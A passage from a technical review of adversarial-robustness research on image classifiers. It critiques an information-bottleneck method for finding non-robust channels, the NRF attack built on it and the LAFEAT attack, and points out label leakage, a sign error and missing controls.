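Kim and colleagues build partly on a method for explaining single predictions. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, wanted a heatmap of the image regions a network relies on. They take the activations R of a middle layer and replace part of each one with noise:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

Each activation has its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise gets through. The noise has the activation's mean and variance over the whole dataset. In the recommended version, Adam starts at λ ≈ 0.993 and takes ten steps on ten noisy copies of the image, minimising the same kind of loss, L_CE + β L_I.

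If noise can replace an activation without harming the prediction, Schulz and colleagues count the activation as irrelevant, whereas Kim and colleagues would count such a channel as robust. Either can be right, since a prediction may withstand noise in a channel because the channel's evidence is strong or because the network doesn't use the channel.

Kim and colleagues' penalty should make channels the classifier ignores non-robust, although the preceding point suggests they would be robust. Kim and colleagues do not discuss this case. Noise in an ignored channel has no effect on L_CE, so L_I alone determines σ_k, and L_I is smallest when the learned variance equals the natural variance. The natural variance is never above T, so the ignored channel becomes non-robust. Training is long enough for this to happen. SoftPlus starts every channel at σ = 0.69, a variance of 0.48. For a channel with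 a natural variance of 0.04, σ⁻ has to fall from 0 to about −1.5, which takes Adam roughly fifteen steps at this learning rate.

The non-robust group probably mixes channels that are easy to disrupt with channels that don't affect the output, and an attacker can use only the first kind. A tester can tell them apart by setting each channel to zero and checking whether the logits change.

Schulz and colleagues' penalty, L_I, compares each noisy activation with a reference distribution that is the same for every image, as the bound on I(Z, X) requires. If their L_I is zero for a region, the network does not need that region to classify the image. Kim and colleagues instead centre the reference distribution on the image's own activations, f_l(X), so the proof of the bound no longer applies.

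A small example, not from either paper, shows that the bound fails. Suppose a channel takes the value 0 on one image and 10 on another, and its natural and learned standard deviations are both 0.2. L_I is then zero, so if the bound held, Z would hold no information about which image went in. But a value near 10 identifies the second image almost with certainty, so if the two images are equally likely, the channel carries one bit.

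The change also alters what β does. In a true bottleneck, adding noise lowers the penalty, because noise destroys information about the image. Here, the penalty pushes each learned variance towards the natural one, so adding noise to a channel already above its natural variance raises the penalty. Raising β strengthens this effect. Since no natural variance exceeds T, a large enough β must leave no channels in the robust group.

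The reported results fit this. As Kim and colleagues raised β, the number of robust channels fell steadily and the number of non-robust channels rose. The accuracy of the robust channels alone first improved and then dropped, and beyond β = 5 the non-robust channels were more accurate in some networks. In *Robust Proxy*, a later paper from the same laboratory that uses the mask to train a defence, Lee and Ro (2023) also found that a higher β lowered the accuracy of the robust channels and raised that of the non-robust ones. Both papers attribute this to β controlling the flow of information. A simpler explanation is that the groups change size. Once the robust group is empty, the "non-robust features" are all of Z, so their accuracy is the same as the whole model's.

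### What each group predicts

In their main test, Kim and colleagues keep one group of channels, set the other to zero, and let the rest of the network classify the result. They fit the masks on clean images, then apply them to those images and to adversarial versions of them. All the networks are adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 0.03. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the strongest of the three attacks in this test.

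| Network and data | Images | All channels | Robust only | Non-robust only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | clean | 79.73 | 99.87 | 34.82 |
| | attacked | 40.32 | 99.85 | 13.66 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | clean | 82.56 | 98.66 | 44.67 |
| | attacked | 45.47 | 97.74 | 17.28 |
| WRN-28-10, SVHN | clean | 93.53 | 99.44 | 70.43 |
| | attacked | 40.61 | 97.58 | 22.78 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | clean | 33.98 | 83.11 | 7.50 |
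| | attacked | 12.00 | 75.69 | 4.03 |
| WRN-28-10, Tiny-ImageNet | clean | 43.13 | 96.35 | 6.07 |
| | attacked | 13.51 | 95.78 | 2.06 |

The robust channels' accuracy barely changes under attack, while the non-robust channels lose more than half of theirs in most rows. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the non-robust accuracy also falls further under stronger attacks, from 34.82% on clean images to 22.82% under FGSM, 20.64% under PGD and 13.66% under Carlini–Wagner. The robust channels classify nearly every image correctly, so they cannot be mostly ignored channels, which was a worry in the last section.

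In a second test, Kim and colleagues took only images on which an attack had succeeded, fitted new masks to those adversarial images, and measured how often the non-robust channels alone gave the same wrong label as the whole network. The labels matched for 93% to 95% of the images on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack and the network, and for 95% to 98% on SVHN. On Tiny-ImageNet they matched for 56% to 66%, still far above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes. The researchers conclude that the non-robust channels are the primary cause of adversarial examples.

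That conclusion needs a comparison with random groups of channels of the same size. Kim and colleagues selected these images because the full Z gives the wrong label, so keeping every channel would score 100%. A random group might also score well, and without its score we can't tell how much of the 93% is due to the mask.

They also made pictures of what each group responds to by adjusting a random image until the chosen channels responded strongly. The pictures for the robust channels resembled the correct class, and those for the non-robust channels resembled the wrong one. For one photograph of a deer, the non-robust channels gave "frog" before any attack, the same label that the attacks produced.

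This result is hard to reconcile with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which non-robust features are patterns that people cannot make out. Kim and colleagues present it as a new finding about such features, but they studied adversarially trained networks, and earlier work they cite had already found that the gradients of such networks look meaningful to people. The frog-like channels in a robust network may therefore have little to do with the faint patterns that an ordinary network learns.

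### The mask may leak the label

The most surprising number in the table is 99.87%, VGG-16's accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images when it uses only its robust channels. With all its channels, its accuracy is 79.73%. Discarding the other channels' activations therefore corrects at least 2,014 mistakes, and it raises a mediocre classifier above the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's catalogue, which reaches 99.5%.

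Lines 8 and 15 of the algorithm suggest why. The optimiser uses each image's correct label to fit the mask, and the test then measures whether the masked activations give that label. The choice of channels can therefore carry information about the label even if the activations themselves don't contain it.

Suppose a network has to classify a picture of a cat as "cat" or "dog", and three channels add +3, +1 and −5 to the cat logit's lead over the dog logit. The total is −1, so the network answers "dog". If we use the correct label to choose which channels to drop, we drop the third and the lead becomes +4. If we use the label "dog" instead, we drop the first two and the lead becomes −5. The network's new answer therefore depends on the label used to choose the channels.

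People who work on explaining classifiers call this label leakage. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines it in terms of the selector, the procedure that chooses which features to keep. A selector has no label leakage if, once the values of the selected features are known, also knowing that the selector chose them does not change the probability of any label. In the cat-and-dog example, knowing that the selector dropped the third channel reveals the label.

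*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that the features chosen by such a selector can predict the label better on average than the full set does if the selector may use the true label, but never if it may not. The proofs assume exact probabilities, which a trained network only approximates, so removing channels that mislead an imperfect network could improve its accuracy without any label leakage. Jethani and colleagues met the same problem in their experiments on medical data. They used methods without access to the label to estimate how much gain approximation error could produce, and found it smaller than the gain of the methods that had the label.

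Alemi and colleagues derive the bottleneck by assuming that Z depends on the label only through the image, which excludes this kind of leak. The assumption fails once an optimiser has used the label to set the noise in Z_I, and a high I(Z, Y) may then reflect label information that the optimiser added.

Schulz and colleagues, who had two versions of their bottleneck, provide the best evidence of how large the effect can be. One version fits λ to each image using the image's label. The other, the readout bottleneck, trains a second network to predict λ from the activations, so it can't use a new image's label. Both versions work on the same ResNet-50, which labels 76.0% of ImageNet images correctly without a bottleneck. In the table, k is the number of activations in the layer.

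| β | Fitted to each image with its label | Predicted without the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01/k | 100.0% | 76.1% |
| 0.1/k | 96.3% | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 42.7% | 30.2% |

Accuracy is close to perfect over most of the range with the label, but the gain never exceeds a tenth of a point without it. Schulz and colleagues explain the first column by the bottleneck learning to suppress "negative evidence", activations that count against the correct class. This is harmless in a heatmap of the evidence for a known class, but it becomes a problem when someone reads the resulting accuracy as a property of the remaining channels.

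Label errors in the test set are another reason for doubt. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had five people check each CIFAR-10 test label that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. In 54 cases, fewer than three of them agreed with the official label, and in 18 of those a majority agreed on a different class. The robust channels of VGG-16 make only 13 errors, so they must give the official label for at least five of those 18 pictures. This is my inference and appears in neither paper. It isn't proof, because networks do learn some of a dataset's labelling mistakes, but it would be strange for a network that misses a fifth of the test set to reproduce those mistakes so well.

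A leak would also explain the result of the second test. If a mask fitted with the correct label moves the channels that support that label into the robust group, the remaining channels will favour the wrong label that the attack produced.

A tester could settle most of this by refitting the mask with a randomly chosen wrong label as a control and checking which class the robust channels predict. If they still predict the true class, the method has found something about the image, but if they predict the random class, it has found the channels that support whatever label the optimiser received.

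### Channels that noise helps

The loss function itself gives a reason to expect the second outcome. The argument is my own, but it needs only the formula for L_I. Write v for a channel's learned variance σ_k² and s for its natural variance σ_zk². The slope of L_I with respect to v is

(v − s) / (2v²)

At an exact minimum of the loss, the slopes of L_CE and βL_I must cancel, so

slope of L_CE = −β (v − s) / (2v²)

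For a robust channel, v is greater than T, and T is at least s, so the right-hand side is negative. At an exact minimum, adding more noise to the channel would therefore lower the expected cross-entropy and improve the prediction of the correct label.

If the three channels in the earlier example had reached a minimum at β = 0.3, the slopes of L_CE would be −0.23, +2.4 and +0.19. Noise would harm the prediction badly in channel 2 and slightly in channel 3, but would help it in channel 1, the robust one.

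Random noise can't help a classifier if only averaging and a linear layer follow Z. Cross-entropy is then a convex (bowl-shaped) function of Z, so spreading values evenly around a point can't lower the average loss. The slope of L_CE would be zero or positive for every channel, every learned variance would end at or below its natural value, and no channel would be robust.

Kim and colleagues do find robust channels, so either the optimiser stops before it reaches the minimum, or there is a nonlinear step between Z and the logits, or both. The optimiser could plausibly stop too soon, since it takes 200 steps with a fresh random draw at each. The nonlinear step could be a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Both VGG-16 and WRN-28-10 normally apply one after the last convolution. If the noise enters before the ReLU, it no longer averages out. An activation of 0 with noise of variance 0.60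 has an average of 0.31 after the ReLU, because the ReLU removes the negative half of the noise and keeps the positive half.

Noise then boosts the channel. The optimiser increases the noise in channels that support the correct class, because the boost lowers the cross-entropy, and reduces it in channels that support a rival class, because there the boost raises the cross-entropy. The robust group would consist of channels that favour the given label, which is what a leak requires, and it would score close to 100% whether or not an attacker could disturb those channels. Anyone with the code can check this by moving the noise to after the ReLU and counting how many robust channels remain.

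### Ordinary networks

Kim and colleagues found the opposite in networks trained without adversarial examples, where the non-robust channels were more accurate than the robust ones and far fewer channels qualified as robust. Their explanation is that an ordinary network also relies on brittle patterns, so predictive power no longer separates robust channels from non-robust ones.

That fits the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. But a smaller group of channels would tend to be less accurate whichever channels it contained, so the difference in group size could also explain the reversal. Comparing groups of equal size would distinguish between the two explanations.

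In either case, the method is least reliable on the networks that are easiest to fool, and there is no good reason to trust its split of an ordinary classifier's channels. Anyone reusing a β from another network on an adversarially trained classifier should first check how many channels fall on each side of the split.

### Using the mask in a robustness test

The mask may still be useful to an attacker, who knows the correct label in a white-box test and is free to use it. If the mask sorts channels by whether they support that label, it may identify activations worth changing. The attack that Kim and colleagues build on it has to be judged by the classifier's accuracy under attack. But the leak undermines the explanation that the attack works because it exploits inherently brittle channels.

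Tolerating noise is also different from resisting an attack. Noise added to Z tests only f_l+ and bypasses f_l, which determines how far a pixel change can move a channel. A channel can therefore be very sensitive to noise but almost impossible to shift within the budget, or tolerate a lot of noise but move far under a small change to the image. If the noise is independent at each position, averaging over the 64 positions in WRN-28-10 also cuts its standard deviation by a factor of eight, but averaging doesn't reduce a shift that an attacker makes in the same direction at all 64.

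A tester who wants to know whether a channel is brittle should therefore measure how far the channel moves under a perturbation within the budget and how much the logits change when it moves that far. Fitting the mask several times with different random noise is also useful for checking whether the same channels come out as non-robust each time. Running the attack with a random mask of the same size is useful too, because if that mask does as well, the bottleneck has added nothing to the attack.

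## Turning the channels into an attack

Kim and colleagues use the mask to build the non-robust feature (NRF) attack by adding one term to the Carlini–Wagner loss. The term measures how strongly the loss responds to the non-robust channels. The attack searches for a small change to the image that favours a wrong class and also makes this response large.

### From noise to gradients

The argument for the extra term starts from the noisy activations that served to fit the mask. Kim and colleagues split the noise levels σ into σ_r, which is zero on every non-robust channel, and σ_nr, which is zero on every robust one. If σ_nr is small, a first-order expansion gives

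f_l+(Z + σ · ε) ≈ f_l+(Z + σ_r · ε) + Δ

Δ = sum over non-robust channels k of (∂f_l+/∂Z_k) · σ_k · ε_k

The first term is the prediction with noise in the robust channels only, which should still be correct. Δ is the error from noise in the non-robust channels.

A large Δ should spoil the prediction. But an attacker can't set σ_nr, because it comes from fitting the mask, and the attack adds no noise to Z. Kim and colleagues therefore enlarge the other factor, the gradient, and argue that this has the same effect. Suppose a score rises by 2 for each unit increase in a channel, and σ_k is 0.2. A typical draw of noise then moves the score by 0.4, and doubling either the gradient or σ_k raises that to 0.8.

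The sign of ε_k is random, however, so Δ raises the correct class's score as often as it lowers it. A large gradient means that the prediction is easy to change, but the NRF attack still needs the Carlini–Wagner loss to change it.

### The objective

Write Z̄ for the activations of the altered image, f_l(X + δ), and L_base for the Carlini–Wagner loss. The gradient on the non-robust channels is

G_nr = i_nr · ∂L_base/∂Z̄

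For WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the gradient has 40,960 entries, and the mask sets those in the robust channels to zero. The attack then solves

min over δ of L_base − ‖i_nr · ∂L_base/∂Z̄‖₂

The minus sign means that minimising the objective makes the gradient larger. In practice, the attack runs as follows:

1. Fit the mask to the clean image and keep it fixed.
2. Write the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), as in the Carlini–Wagner attack.
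3. Run the altered image through the network, storing Z̄, and compute L_base from the scores.
4. Differentiate L_base with respect to Z̄.
5. Multiply the result by i_nr and take its Euclidean length.
6. Subtract that length from L_base, differentiate the difference with respect to w, and update w with Adam.
7. Repeat from step 3.

Kim and colleagues run the attack for 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and c = 0.1, the same settings as for their Carlini–Wagner attack. The added term has no coefficient of its own, so its strength depends on the size of the weights in f_l+.

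### A sign error in the printed loss

The paper gives the base loss as

‖δ‖₂ + c · max(max over i ≠ Y of f_i − f_Y, 0)

where f_i is the score of class i and Y is the correct label. (The last subscript in the paper is i, but only Y makes sense.) This is the loss for a targeted attack, with the correct label as the target. Hoki Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, the manual of a software library of attacks, sets out both forms:

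- Targeted at class t: max(max over i ≠ t of f_i − f_t, −κ)
- Untargeted: max(f_Y − max over i ≠ Y of f_i, −κ)

The constant κ sets the lead the wrong class must reach before the optimiser stops trying to increase it. Kim and colleagues set κ to 0. A targeted attack makes sense only if t is a wrong class, and *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) includes this condition in its definition.

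The toy classifier used earlier to illustrate PGD gave the original image logits of 4.40 for the correct class A and 3.98 for B. The printed loss takes the larger of 3.98 − 4.40 and 0, which is 0. Its gradient is also 0, so only ‖δ‖₂ is left to minimise, and that is smallest when the image doesn't change. The attack would leave every correctly classified image unchanged and push the misclassified ones back towards their correct classes.

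The reported results rule this out. On the adversarially trained WRN-28-10, accuracy fell from 82.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 17.1% under attack, so the experiments must have used the opposite sign. The untargeted base loss is

L_base = ‖δ‖₂ + c · max(f_Y − max over i ≠ Y of f_i, 0)

For the toy image, the second part is now 0.42c, and it falls as B catches up with A.

### Differentiating twice

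Step 4 computes a gradient, and step 6 differentiates the length of that gradient. The attack therefore needs second derivatives of the loss. Write H for the table of second derivatives of L_base with respect to Z̄, B for the derivative of Z̄ with respect to the image, and v for the masked gradient divided by its length. The chain rule gives

gradient of the added length with respect to the image = Bᵀ H v

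For WRN-28-10, H has 40,960² entries, or about 1.7 billion. Automatic differentiation can compute the product H v with one more backward pass, without building H.

The amount of extra computation depends on where the attacker cuts the network. As a rough rule, differentiating a computation takes twice as much work as running it. Counting a forward pass as one unit, a Carlini–Wagner step takes three units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. If the cut is close to the input, an NRF step takes about nine: one for the forward pass, two for the first gradient, and six to differentiate through both. Kim and colleagues cut at the last convolutional layer, where the extra work covers only the few operations in f_l+ and is almost negligible. These are estimates from the structure of the computation, not measurements from the paper. Fitting the mask also takes little computation.

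In PyTorch, the added term works only if the tester computes the first gradient with `create_graph=True`. With `retain_graph=True` alone, the program runs without any warning but treats the gradient as a constant, so the attack becomes an ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack.

### Logits or probabilities

If H is zero, the added term provides no direction, however large the gradient is. This happens when the scores in L_base are logits and the network uses ReLU.

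A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so each logit is a linear function of the activations until some unit switches on or off. Suppose Z̄ feeds straight into the averaging step and the classification layer. For a given class Y and closest rival j, the gradient of Y's logit lead with respect to Z̄ is then the same for every image. In each channel, it equals the difference between the two classes' weights divided by the 64 positions. The gradient's length changes only when another class becomes the closest rival or, if the attacker cuts the network before the last ReLU, when an activation crosses zero. Between these changes, the length has zero slope, and each NRF step is identical to a Carlini–Wagner step.

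Attacks on explanation methods ran into the same obstacle. Some of these methods use the gradient with respect to the image to show which pixels mattered, so altering the explanation requires differentiating that gradient. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) found that this gave too little information to guide the attack, and got much better results after smoothing the gradient of ReLU. It attributes the failure to the second derivatives of a class probability all being zero in a ReLU network, but this is strictly true only of logits. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, during the attack and then tested the images on the original network. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) makes the same substitution, without retraining, to measure how inputs interact.

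Smoothing replaces ReLUs that come after Z̄, so it helps the NRF attack only if there are any. It has no effect if only averaging and a linear layer follow Z̄.

Softmax adds the missing curvature. In an example with two classes and a single activation h, suppose the correct class's logit exceeds the other's by 2h. If p is the probability of the correct class, the margin in probabilities is p − (1 − p), and its gradient with respect to h is 4p(1 − p). The table omits the constant c, which multiplies every value equally.

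| p | Gradient of the logit margin | Gradient of the probability margin | Total push if the attack raises this gradient | Total push if it lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.19 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The probability gradient is largest at the decision boundary, p = 0.5, so an attack that raises the gradient pulls the image towards the boundary. The last two columns, also for probabilities, give the combined push towards the boundary as a multiple of the push from the Carlini–Wagner margin alone. With u = 2p − 1, the margin is u and its gradient is 1 − u². Subtracting the gradient from the margin gives u − (1 − u²), whose slope in u is 1 + 2u, or 2.8 at p = 0.95.

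With κ = 0, the margin part of L_base and its gradient drop to zero as soon as the wrong class leads. The added term therefore lowers the objective most just before the label changes and not at all afterwards. The optimiser can still cross the decision boundary because its steps are finite, but minimising ‖δ‖₂ then moves the image back towards it. The final image may end up on the correct side, so a tester should save the smallest successful change from the run.

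The paper doesn't state clearly whether its scores are probabilities or logits. Its bottleneck loss takes the logarithm of the network's output, which makes sense only for probabilities. But many implementations return logits and leave softmax to the loss function, and the original Carlini–Wagner attack also uses logits. Anyone reproducing the attack should check Kim and colleagues' released code to see whether a softmax comes before L_base.

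Using probabilities also has a drawback, because the gradient shrinks when the model is confident. In the two-class example, it is only 0.004 at p = 0.999. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on two small CIFAR-10 networks. With logits, the attack succeeded on every image. With an objective based on softmax outputs or cross-entropy, success fell to 88.62% on one network and 93.41% on the other. A sensible compromise, which neither paper tests, is to compute the margin in the base loss from the logits and only the added gradient term from the probabilities.

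### What the mask can change

In the two-class example, the added term changes the strength of the push but not the line along which it acts. Increasing the gradient has the same effect as using a larger c. The choice of channels matters only through their total weight, so any other mask with the same total would give the same attack.

With more classes, the mask has more influence, but within a limit that follows from the formula Bᵀ H v. (The derivation is not in the paper.) Suppose f_l+ is piecewise linear, as it is in a ReLU network, and write W for the derivative of the logits with respect to Z̄ and S for the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Away from the points where a unit switches on or off, H = Wᵀ S W, so

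Bᵀ H v = (W B)ᵀ a, with a = S W v

W B is the derivative of the logits with respect to the image, and a has one entry per class. The added term's direction is therefore a weighted sum of the ten logits' gradients, and the mask affects only the weights. An output-only attack could take the same step if given those weights. The NRF attack cannot use directions that move the non-robust channels but lie outside the span of the logits' gradients.

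The weights can still matter. Suppose the classifier gives an image of class A probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. Channel 1 feeds only B's logit and channel 2 feeds only C's, both with weight 2. The table shows how the added term pushes each logit when the mask selects each channel.

| Channel in the mask | A's logit | B's logit | C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | −0.22 | +0.31 | −0.10 |
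| Channel 2 | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

With channel 1, the term lowers the correct class's score and raises its closest rival's, as an attacker would want, but with channel 2 it has a weak opposite effect. One mask can therefore work better than another because of which classes its channels contribute to, even if all the channels are equally brittle.

### Raising and lowering the gradients

Kim and colleagues tested the choice of channels by running four versions of the attack, which raise or lower the gradient on either the non-robust or the robust channels. They attacked 18 models, one for each combination of two architectures, three datasets and three training methods (ordinary adversarial training and two variants, TRADES and MART). The table gives the percentage accuracy of the nine WRN-28-10 models after the attacks.

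| Data | Training | Clean | Non-robust raised | Robust raised | Non-robust lowered | Robust lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 82.6 | 17.1 | 28.9 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| | TRADES | 83.0 | 26.8 | 30.3 | 73.9 | 79.9 |
| | MART | 83.4 | 19.6 | 24.5 | 74.3 | 79.4 |
| SVHN | ordinary | 93.5 | 13.4 | 15.6 | 88.0 | 93.4 |
| | TRADES | 93.9 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 88.1 | 93.3 |
| | MART | 94.1 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 87.7 | 91.5 |
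| Tiny-ImageNet | ordinary | 43.1 | 5.3 | 15.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| | TRADES | 47.2 | 9.6 | 16.9 | 40.9 | 44.4 |
| | MART | 48.5 | 9.9 | 17.2 | 41.3 | 45.7 |

These figures imply that L_base used probabilities, or something else with curvature, rather than logits, unless the code differs from the paper in some other way. With logits, the added term would have no slope, so raising and lowering it would give the same accuracy. On the first model, the two accuracies differ by almost 58 points.

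Raising the non-robust gradients lowers accuracy more than raising the robust ones does on all 18 models. The gap averages 6.8 points and ranges from 0.9 on the WRN-28-10 to 15.5 on the VGG-16, both trained with MART on SVHN. Kim and colleagues conclude that the robust gradients give a weaker attack because they don't act directly on the brittle features.

Whether the attack raises or lowers the gradient matters far more than which channels it uses. For the non-robust channels, the difference between raising and lowering averages 46 points. The two-class example predicts a large difference without assuming anything about brittleness. When the attack lowers the gradient, the total push at p = 0.95 is −0.8, so the attack moves confidently classified images away from the boundary and they keep their labels. The high accuracies in the last two columns are therefore weak evidence that robust channels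 resist attack.

The robust channels also make a strong attack. On the first model in the table, the plain Carlini–Wagner attack leaves 45.5% accuracy. Adding the robust channels' gradient lowers this by 16.6 points, and using the non-robust channels instead lowers it by another 11.8. On SVHN with MART, the robust channels lower accuracy by 33.3 points and the non-robust channels by 34.2. Most of the improvement on these two models therefore comes from adding a gradient term, whichever channels it uses.

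One pattern suggests that the two groups differ in more than total weight. In the two-class example, the group with more total weight would leave less accuracy than the other when the attack raises its gradient, and more when the attack lowers it. But the non-robust channels leave less accuracy when their gradient is raised, and the robust channels leave more when theirs is lowered on 17 of the 18 models. The groups may feed different classes, as in the three-class example, which would fit the suspicion that the mask sorts channels by whether they support the correct label.

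Kim and colleagues don't report the controls that would isolate the mask's contribution. Four more runs on the same images would go a long way:

- Random masks with as many channels as the non-robust group, drawn several times, for comparison with the 17.1% that the non-robust mask leaves on the first model.
- A mask that keeps every channel. This gradient is at least as long as that of either group, and it needs no bottleneck at all.
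- The robust mask, with its term scaled up or down until it starts at the same length as the non-robust one. This removes differences that come only from the number of channels or the size of their weights.
- The plain Carlini–Wagner attack with a larger c, since that is all the added term amounts to with two classes.

The tester should record the size of δ in every run. L_base penalises large changes instead of forbidding them, so a version of the attack that pushes harder towards a wrong label may also produce a larger change to the image. Kim and colleagues report only accuracies for their four versions, and part of the gap between the channel groups could come from differences in the size of δ.

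## Other attacks that read intermediate layers

The NRF attack only reweights the gradients of the classifier's own logits, so it can't move the image in a direction outside their span. *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) avoids this limit by training a small extra classifier on a hidden layer and attacking its logits together with those of the real classifier. The extra logits' gradients are generally not combinations of the original ones, so on CIFAR-10 they provide up to ten new directions.

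The idea came from an experiment in which Yu and colleagues attacked only the extra classifier. On seven published defences, images that fooled a classifier on an early block of layers often fooled the whole network too. But some of those defences, such as neural level sets, resisted PGD for numerical reasons. A classifier newly trained on a hidden layer probably avoids that problem because nothing has inflated its logits, so the attack's success doesn't show that the layer is unusually vulnerable.

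### How LAFEAT works

The attack needs some preparation, which a tester does once per model, and then a loop for each image.

1. Freeze the network, including the stored statistics of its normalisation layers.
2. On each residual block (a group of convolutions that adds its result to its own input), average every channel over its positions and feed the averages to one new linear layer with an output per class. Train only that layer, on the ordinary training set.
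3. Run a trial attack with each block in turn, giving it the same weight as the output, and keep the block that lowers accuracy most. This is usually the last block but one, so a tester in a hurry can skip the search.
4. For each image, compute the output logits z_o and the hidden classifier's logits z_l. Compute the correct class's lead over the best wrong class in each, σ_o and σ_l.
5. Stop if σ_o is zero or negative, because the attack has succeeded.
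6. Mix the two sets of logits: z = β · z_o/σ_o + (1 − β) · z_l/σ_l. If σ_l is zero or negative, set β to 1 for this step, which drops the hidden layer.
7. Take the sign of the gradient of the cross-entropy of z, and step in that direction. The step size shrinks linearly from 2ε to zero, and a momentum term carries over part of the previous move.
8. If the image survives, try other values of β, then repeat the search with each wrong class as a target.

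LAFEAT (2021) divides logits by their lead, which is the rescaling recommended earlier for output-only attacks, with t = 1. The baseline therefore needs it too.

### One mixing step

Suppose a classifier has three classes, A is the correct class, and β is 0.5. The last two rows of this example give the slope of the loss with respect to each logit, which determines how strongly the attack pushes that logit.

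| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output logits | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Hidden classifier's logits | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Output logits divided by their lead, 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Hidden logits divided by their lead, 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mixed logits | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Softmax of the mixed logits | 0.716 | 0.160 | 0.124 |
| Push on the output logits | −0.071 | +0.040 | +0.031 |
| Push on the hidden logits | −0.284 | +0.160 | +0.124 |

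The attack pushes the hidden logits four times as hard as the output logits because the lead in the hidden logits is a quarter of the size. Using both sets of logits also narrows the gap between the wrong classes. With the output logits alone, the attack would push B about 4.5 times as hard as C, but here it pushes B only 1.3 times as hard, because the hidden classifier nearly confuses A with C.

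If the hidden lead shrank to 0.01, the attack would push the hidden logits 200 times as hard as the output logits, so it would target the hidden layer almost exclusively. Once the lead turned negative, dividing by it would reverse the push and restore the correct class in the hidden classifier. Yu and colleagues say they drop a fooled layer because this speeds up the attack, but dropping it is also necessary to prevent this reversal.

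Three details can trip up anyone who codes the attack from the paper:

- The symbol β has two meanings. In the formula for choosing a layer, it multiplies the hidden logits, but in the algorithm it multiplies the output logits. The layer formula also mixes the raw logits before rescaling them, which in this example would push both sets equally.
- As in the output-only version, the program must treat σ_o and σ_l as constants when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, in an output-only run with two classes, the rescaled lead is always exactly 1, so the loss never changes and the gradient is zero.
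- The printed algorithm starts the momentum variable at 0. Taken literally, the first step would ignore the gradient and darken almost every pixel. The variable should start at the image.

The second and third points follow from the formulas and are not in the paper.

### Scores against AutoAttack

Yu and colleagues compared LAFEAT with AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 models. The table shows the robust accuracy (%) of eight of them at an L∞ budget of 8/255, except for TRADES and neural level sets, where the budget is 0.031. The lighter version of LAFEAT uses 100 iterations and six values of β, and the heavier one uses 1,000 iterations and ten values. Both try every wrong class as a target.

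| Defence | AutoAttack | LAFEAT, lighter | LAFEAT, heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.04 | 59.97 | 59.94 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 52.98 | 52.94 |
| Neural level sets | 40.22 | 39.81 | 39.77 |
| MMA | 40.21 | 39.84 | 39.74 |
| Feature scattering | 36.64 | 36.02 | 35.94 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 36.45 | 35.24 | 35.14 |
| Stylized adversarial defense | 13.42 | 11.16 | 11.09 |
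| Manifold regularization | 1.35 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Forward passes per image, at most | 8,300 | 6,000 | 100,000 |

LAFEAT reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on all 20 models, and also on four CIFAR-100 models. But the margin is small on the strongest defences, where it matters most. On the 12 CIFAR-10 models that kept more than 43% accuracy under AutoAttack, the heavier version of LAFEAT lowered accuracy by a further 0.10 to 0.22 points, or 10 to 22 of the 10,000 test images. All the larger gaps are on weaker defences, where AutoAttack had already revealed most of the weakness. For example, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Stylized adversarial defense from a reported 78.68% to 13.42%.

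The heavier version of LAFEAT uses about 12 times as many forward passes as AutoAttack and almost 17 times as many as the lighter version, which it never beats by more than 0.10 points. The lighter version uses fewer forward passes than AutoAttack but may use more compute overall, because every LAFEAT iteration also needs a backward pass, while the 5,000 queries of AutoAttack's Square Attack do not. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes and AutoAttack's 8,300 passes include those queries, the lighter version uses the equivalent of about 18,000 forward passes and AutoAttack at most 14,900. These totals are estimates from the published counts, and the actual compute depends on the model because both attacks stop early on images they have already fooled.

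Training the extra classifiers adds computation. The instructions for the released code, Yu, Gao and Xu's *LAFEAT attack* (2021), set this training to 100 epochs, which takes five million forward passes on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 500 for each test image. The frozen network always gives the same values for the same image, so a tester can avoid most of this computation by storing each image's averaged channels once and training the linear layer on the stored values. This works only if the training images are not randomly changed during training.

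### How much the hidden layer contributes

LAFEAT combines the hidden layer with three components that need only the classifier's output: the rescaled loss, the shrinking step size and the targeted runs. Yu and colleagues tested every combination of these four components on 14 defences and counted how often each combination beat AutoAttack.

| Output-side components | Without the hidden layer | With the hidden layer |
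|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
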